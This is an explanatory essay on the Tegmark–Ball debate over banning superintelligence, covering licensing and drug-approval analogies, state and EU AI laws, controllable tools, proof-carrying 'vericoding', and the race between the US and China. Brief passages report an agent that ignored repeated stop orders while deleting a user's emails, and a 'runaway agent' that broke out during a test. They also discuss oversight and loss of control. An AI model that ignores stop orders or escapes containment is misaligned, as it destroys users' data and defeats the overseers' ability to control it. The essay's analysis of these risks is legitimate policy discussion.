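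Tegmark accepted that people have usually learned from mistakes. They used fire before they wrote fire codes, and drove cars before they required seat belts. But he argued that technology keeps getting more powerful, and that eventually even one mistake becomes unacceptable. He noted that nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb and face a lawsuit only if it causes harm, and that he can't start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory even if he promises to be careful.

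Tegmark compared recursive self-improvement to gain-of-function research, in which biologists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Scientists need special laboratories and prior permission for the riskiest of this work, but companies need neither for what he called "digital gain-of-function research".

The reasoning is sound, and Ball largely granted it for extreme risks. He and Tegmark disagree about whether the AI systems companies are about to build are that dangerous. Hydrogen bombs are a weak precedent for settling this, because governments had seen what nuclear weapons do before they wrote the rules. Gain-of-function research is a better one, because governments demand precautions even though nobody can be sure that a particular experiment would start a pandemic. Tegmark would keep ordinary liability for less dangerous AI, so someone would still have to judge which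 systems are too dangerous to leave to liability before anything went wrong.

### Who would use the power to refuse

Ball expects everyone whom AI threatens to lobby any regulator with authority over such a general technology. Unions and established industries could press it to reject a model because it might eliminate jobs. He would not worry much about a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, since he expects all nine justices would vote no. But he thinks a board of stakeholders judging whether a model was good for the economy might block something valuable.

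Tegmark sees the FDA as a cautionary example. Its trials measure average results across large groups, which he says makes them a poor fit for personalised cancer treatment, but the people who run the trials have reasons to keep them.

Tegmark "totally" agreed that this could happen. He suggested starting with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government. He said the FDA's faults are a reason to reform it, not to close it. A narrow mandate is a good answer to Ball, but it may not stay narrow, because many signatories care more about jobs or human dignity than about a takeover. Tegmark's own 2023 proposal was much broader and would also have had auditors assess "ethical considerations".

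Critics of federal review made similar points. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned that even voluntary review could favour established companies. The Cato Institute (2026) predicted that an AI version of the FDA would punish companies the government disliked.

Ball also feared a monopoly. He argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. If the law allows only one approved group to do so, that group ends up with the most powerful technology in the world, and Ball fears tyranny most. Tegmark never answered this directly. The closest he came was to say that signatories such as Bernie Sanders think the race itself will concentrate power in a small clique in San Francisco. A licence open to any company that meets the standard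 would avoid a monopoly, but a ban with a single authorised project would not. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the risk is smaller than on the present course.

### Where a licence differs from a prohibition

Ball noticed early in the debate that Tegmark was defending a ban by describing a licensing system. In his closing remarks, he added that Tegmark had spent little time on the ban itself. Ball had been much more open to asking laboratories for test-based guarantees than to the Statement on Superintelligence.

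A prohibition and an approval requirement have the same effect as long as no developer can win approval. In 2023 Tegmark wrote that regulators should not license uncontrollable AI until they had sufficient protocols to keep it in check. But drug companies may invent any compound, and the FDA steps in only before they test it on people and again before they sell it, whereas the statement would prohibit the development of superintelligence itself. By the time a company had built a superintelligence and applied for permission to release it, people would already have faced much of the risk that Tegmark describes. An approval system would therefore need a checkpoint before training, which his 2023 proposal included but his account of the FDA leaves out.

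Drug approval also has no counterpart to the statement's second condition, "strong public buy-in". The FDA assesses whether a medicine is safe and effective, not whether the public wants it. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with compulsory registration and pregnancy tests but no public vote. Approving a medicine without a vote is reasonable because patients can refuse to take it. An "FDA for AI" that worked perfectly could approve a safe superintelligence that most people did not want, so an elected body would have to decide whether it had enough public support.

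### Whether sandwiches are still more regulated

Tegmark likes to say that the United States has more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence. An inspector has to check the kitchen before a restaurant opens, whereas OpenAI could legally release a superintelligence across the street. Ball first responded that America overregulates sandwiches.

Tegmark's claim that no binding American rule stopped a company from launching a model was correct when the debate came out in November 2025, but lawmakers had begun to act. California's governor had signed SB 53, the first US state law aimed at the safety of the most advanced models, on 29 September, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The law firm Steptoe considers the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose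 models the closest existing legislation to California's.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same publications; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement |
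| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent safety audits every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In stages, with duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |

None of these laws requires a developer of general-purpose models to get safety approval before release. The EU can order a dangerous model off the market, but only after its release. New York's law is the closest to a licensing requirement, because a large developer may not operate there without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts but no safety information, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The National Law Review described an earlier version of the bill that barred companies from deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm,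 but the final text has no such clause.

The federal government considered going further. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in May 2026 that companies should release new models only once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The order that Trump signed on 2 June, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, and states that nothing in the section on this access authorises mandatory licensing. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, by then its president and chief executive, called the order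 a step in the right direction but asked for mandatory review with the power to block a release.

By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and could challenge a refusal in federal court. As Stan describes it, the government could stop a model, but a company would not necessarily need approval before releasing one. Drug law was similar before 1962. An application went through automatically unless the FDA rejected it in time, and Kelsey stopped thalidomide under that law.

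## Controllable AI tools as the alternative to superintelligence

Tegmark does not accept that banning superintelligence would mean having less AI. In the debate Shapira hosted, he complained that many people he talks to in Congress think the only choice is to go forward or stop. He sees two paths for development. Companies can push ahead with controllable tools, which are AI systems that do useful work and that people can still direct and stop, or they can commit fully to superintelligence, which InternetUA reported he regards as a new species and not simply a tool.

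One of Tegmark's standard examples of an AI tool is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and helps researchers look for drugs. He also expects AI tools to help cure cancer, and thinks self-driving cars could soon save over a million lives a year. That figure is optimistic, because about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. Safe self-driving cars would have to replace almost every human driver, including in countries where few people can afford a new car.

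### What makes an AI system a tool

AlphaFold and self-driving cars are easy cases because each does one kind of work. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and Tegmark's colleague at FLI, has a definition that also covers harder ones. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, looks at a system's autonomy (how independently it acts), its generality (how many kinds of task it can handle) and its intelligence (how well it does them). He locates the danger where a system has all three to a high degree, which he said only humans did at the time. Tegmark used the same scheme on stage that November, according to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, and said that tools have one or two of the three. Their examples fit roughly as follows:

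| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| Superintelligence | High | High | High |

AI tools can still be dangerous. Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw, which is risky in a different way from a pet tiger. He would have regulators closely examine an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses, even if it did nothing else and never acted by itself.

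Aguirre also says that control would require people to make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acts alone, he says, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do, which means giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Tegmark's safety standards would require the same kind of number, which nobody can yet calculate for a general system.

Tegmark is less consistent about whether controllable AI must be narrow. In April 2026 he told a panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders that the good path leads to AI that is "narrow and controllable", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. But under his November definition, a highly capable chatbot that only answers questions would be a tool because it lacks autonomy, even though it is not narrow.

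### Safe superintelligence in 20 years or a sprint in three

Tegmark told Ball there was little to gain from sprinting to superintelligence in three years. He said that if people could build it safely in 20 years, they would be much better off using AI tools until then. Aguirre makes the same argument but admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

A rough calculation shows how many lives the delay could lose. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose superintelligence would end those deaths in three years and tools would not. Waiting another 17 years would then mean about 170 million more deaths, or 2% of the world's population. The delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than two percentage points. It would not be justified at Ball's 0.01%, but it would be if even a small part of Tegmark's 90% chance of losing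 control would end in extinction. The calculation understates the deaths from waiting by leaving out other diseases, and overstates them by leaving out anything tools might cure in the meantime.

### Code that comes with a proof

Tegmark also has a technical proposal for getting useful work out of AI systems that are too powerful to trust. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) suggested that people should have the most powerful neural networks discover new methods and write them down as ordinary software, with a proof that the software does what it should. People would then deploy the software and not the networks themselves. Tegmark said that if Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the code rather than steer the rocket, and then they would verify it.

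In what Tegmark calls "vericoding", a person writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must do, and an AI model writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, tested how well models can do this. One task asks for a program that adds two binary numbers. The specification says that if both inputs contain only zeros and ones, the output must too, and its value must equal their sum. A checking program either accepted the proof or sent the errors back to the model, which usually got five attempts.

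The method works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark said a checker needs only 300 lines of Python. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the checker will reject any invalid proof.

In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny does much of the proving automatically, which probably helps explain the gap. On the easier job of proving that existing code meets its specification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Web Summit's account of his November appearance mistakenly gives 96% as the rate for vericoding. Most of the tasks involved a single function, so the results provided little evidence of how models would perform on large programs.

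Verifying larger programs became feasible less than a year later. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

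EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude analyzed 239 programs used to test software libraries. Developers normally run these programs on huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in any of them. Testing alone could never show this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs of that size. But the proofs assume a simplified model of one type of chip and operating system, and apply only to the parts of each library that the test programs use. They also don't show that a library gives correct answers, since a program that always returned the wrong result without crashing would pass.

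### What a proof leaves out

A proof is only as good as its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns an empty list meets it. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their own benchmark that allowed similarly trivial solutions.

For many jobs, nobody knows how to write a specification. A self-driving car must avoid pedestrians, but no one has defined a pedestrian in terms of the pixels in a camera image. An engineer could prove that a protein-folding program never connects to the internet, but only laboratory experiments can show that its predictions are right. Tegmark's best examples of tools are therefore mostly neural networks that people use directly, though he wants to avoid using the most powerful networks this way. He conjectures that smarter networks will be able to write down a larger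 share of what they know, just as people can write code and cats can't. He may be right, but there are things people still can't write down, such as how they recognise a face.

The Chinese researcher Zeng Yi raised a more basic doubt at the Sanders panel. He said AI with mathematically proven 100% safety may be impossible because of the limits that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing found in mathematics. Those limits rule out a single method for settling every question about every program, but they don't prevent anyone from proving a particular property of a particular program, as Claude did 239 times. Zeng's conclusion may still be correct, because nobody has defined "safe" precisely enough to prove that an AI is safe.

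Vericoding also leaves the original network unverified. Tegmark expects networks to get better at vericoding as they approach superintelligence, so the plan requires building and running a network close to superintelligence. The proof covers the code that the network writes, but not what the network does while writing it. OpenAI's runaway agent, for example, broke out during a test, before deployment.

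### Ball's GPT-7 and the systems of late 2026

Ball's hypothetical GPT-7, which would solve mathematics, speed up AI research and outdo every lawyer and programmer without being dangerous, is hard to classify as either a controllable tool or superintelligence. It has high intelligence and generality, so under Aguirre's scheme its classification depends on its autonomy. It is a tool, though one that needs great care, if it only answers questions, but it belongs with superintelligence if it pursues goals for weeks by itself. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to stop people from easily turning a very general and capable system into an autonomous one. The same GPT-7 could therefore be either, depending on what software its users connected to it.

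Tegmark did not say in the debate which path GPT-7 was on. He cited a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) he had helped write, under which GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%. These scores are now outdated because companies have since released far stronger models. They also could not have shown which path GPT-7 was on, because they measure abilities such as reasoning and memory, not how independently a system acts.

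Ball expected such a system by about 2030, and parts of it have arrived early. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The same month, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), from Anthropic, presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote largely autonomously in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, the language in which models had solved only 27% of the vericoding tasks a year earlier. Giella reported that in November an Anthropic employee posted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that prompted Alexandr Wang's warning. Anthropic also estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

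These systems are hard to call tools if judged by Tegmark's three properties. They solve problems that the best mathematicians could not solve, write software and do research, and work for days without much help. They do better on control, at least in mathematics. Anthropic's staff chose the theorem and could have stopped Claude at any time. The staff also didn't have to take the result on trust, because a proof checker had verified every step. This arrangement is close to what Tegmark proposed in his talk.

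AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker that can tell whether a new training method will make the next model more deceptive. Supervisors must therefore judge work they may not fully understand, and that work produces a more capable system. Claude is arguably a controllable tool when it proves theorems, but less so when it helps build its successor. This difference supports Ball's warning that banning whole models would take away valuable uses. It also suggests that a narrower rule against unsupervised self-improvement, which Tegmark has also called for, could preserve most of those uses.

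### Whether tools stay tools

Customers have good reasons to want more autonomy, since a system that waits for approval at every step takes more time and adds to its owner's wage bill. If OpenAI had assigned one person to watch every ten agents working on Navier–Stokes, it would have needed a thousand people on duty around the clock. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that companies had already turned their attention from assistants to agents.

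Delegation can go wrong even in small matters. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the Sanders panel about a researcher at Meta who asked an AI agent to clean up an inbox. The agent began deleting all the emails and ignored repeated orders to stop. Zeng said people used to decide whether to use what an AI system produced, and that handing over this decision is one way they could lose control.

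The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They accept that if a person must approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. But they list many other forms of control, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a system can access. They expect companies to use these because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

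Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and dropped out. But the essay says that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so the example also shows what a regulator can do. The failures were easier to respond to because they were crashes, which happened one at a time and were visible to regulators. The market would have less chance to react to a system that hid its mistakes or made an irreversible one.

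Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also rests on a prediction that AI will not become much more capable than people who use it. They expected machines to far outperform humans at few real-world tasks, as they do at chess. Mathematics now looks like one of those tasks. This weakens their claim that human abilities are close to the limit in most fields, but it doesn't refute them, since a theorem gives nobody power over other people.

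### China and the "suicide race"

Tegmark told Ball that the main argument in Washington against regulation is that China will build superintelligence first if the United States doesn't. He called this "baloney" because it conflates two races. The first is for economic, technological and military dominance, and a country wins it by building controllable tools. The second is a race to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He calls this one a "suicide race" because the winner loses power too. He expects China's leaders to stay out of that race because they like control.

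Tegmark has argued this since at least 2024. In November of that year he predicted, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, that the US and China would each adopt their own safety standards to protect their power and then jointly press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium, but no such treaty exists.

Tegmark's evidence includes a story he said Elon Musk told him, about meeting senior Chinese officials in spring 2023 and warning them that if anyone in China built a superintelligence, it would run the country instead of the Communist Party. By Tegmark's account, Musk saw "a lot of long faces", and China rolled out its first AI regulations within a month. But China already had rules for recommendation algorithms, and the meeting can't have prompted its draft rules for generative AI, which were published in April 2023, before Musk's visit at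 the end of May.

Two Chinese experts on the Sanders panel partly support Tegmark. Zeng said there was still no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe, and no practical way to do it. He said that he and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, had backed the statement. Xue called the idea of a race between the United States and China "inaccurate". He described a global competition to build the best model that is also safe and reliable, which resembles Tegmark's first race. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng belongs to it, but neither speaks for the government. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who does, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate with confidence without working brakes. He was arguing for safety, but he also assumed that China wants to accelerate.

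Xue's account of Chinese regulation is less helpful to Tegmark. He said the government acts quickly, accepts that its rules will have holes and updates them as the technology changes. It avoids heavy punishment unless the public is in clear danger. This is closer to Ball's approach of learning from experience than to requiring approval in advance. The rules that Xue and Zeng described mostly concern data, online content and the protection of children. They show that Beijing wants to control what AI tells its citizens, but not that it would recognise a dangerous system in time. Tegmark told Ball that a company may not realise what it has built, and a government could make the same mistake.

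The "suicide race" argument also works only if governments share Tegmark's pessimism. Suppose a government thinks whoever builds superintelligence first has a one in five chance of keeping control of it, and is sure its rival will go ahead. Staying out leaves the government with a four in five chance of disaster and a one in five chance of living under its rival's power. If it races and wins, the risk of disaster is the same, but it might end up in charge. Staying out makes sense only if the government believes nobody could keep control, racing would make disaster more likely, or its rival would stop too.

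Tegmark told the Sanders panel that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev cooperated on nuclear weapons without trusting each other, because each knew an attack would be suicide. But nobody doubted what nuclear weapons would do, whereas Trump still talks about superintelligence as a prize. After the panel, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. Ball was less worried about China than Tegmark's usual opponents in Washington are, and told Shapira that Chinese dominance would be bad, but not the worst possible outcome.
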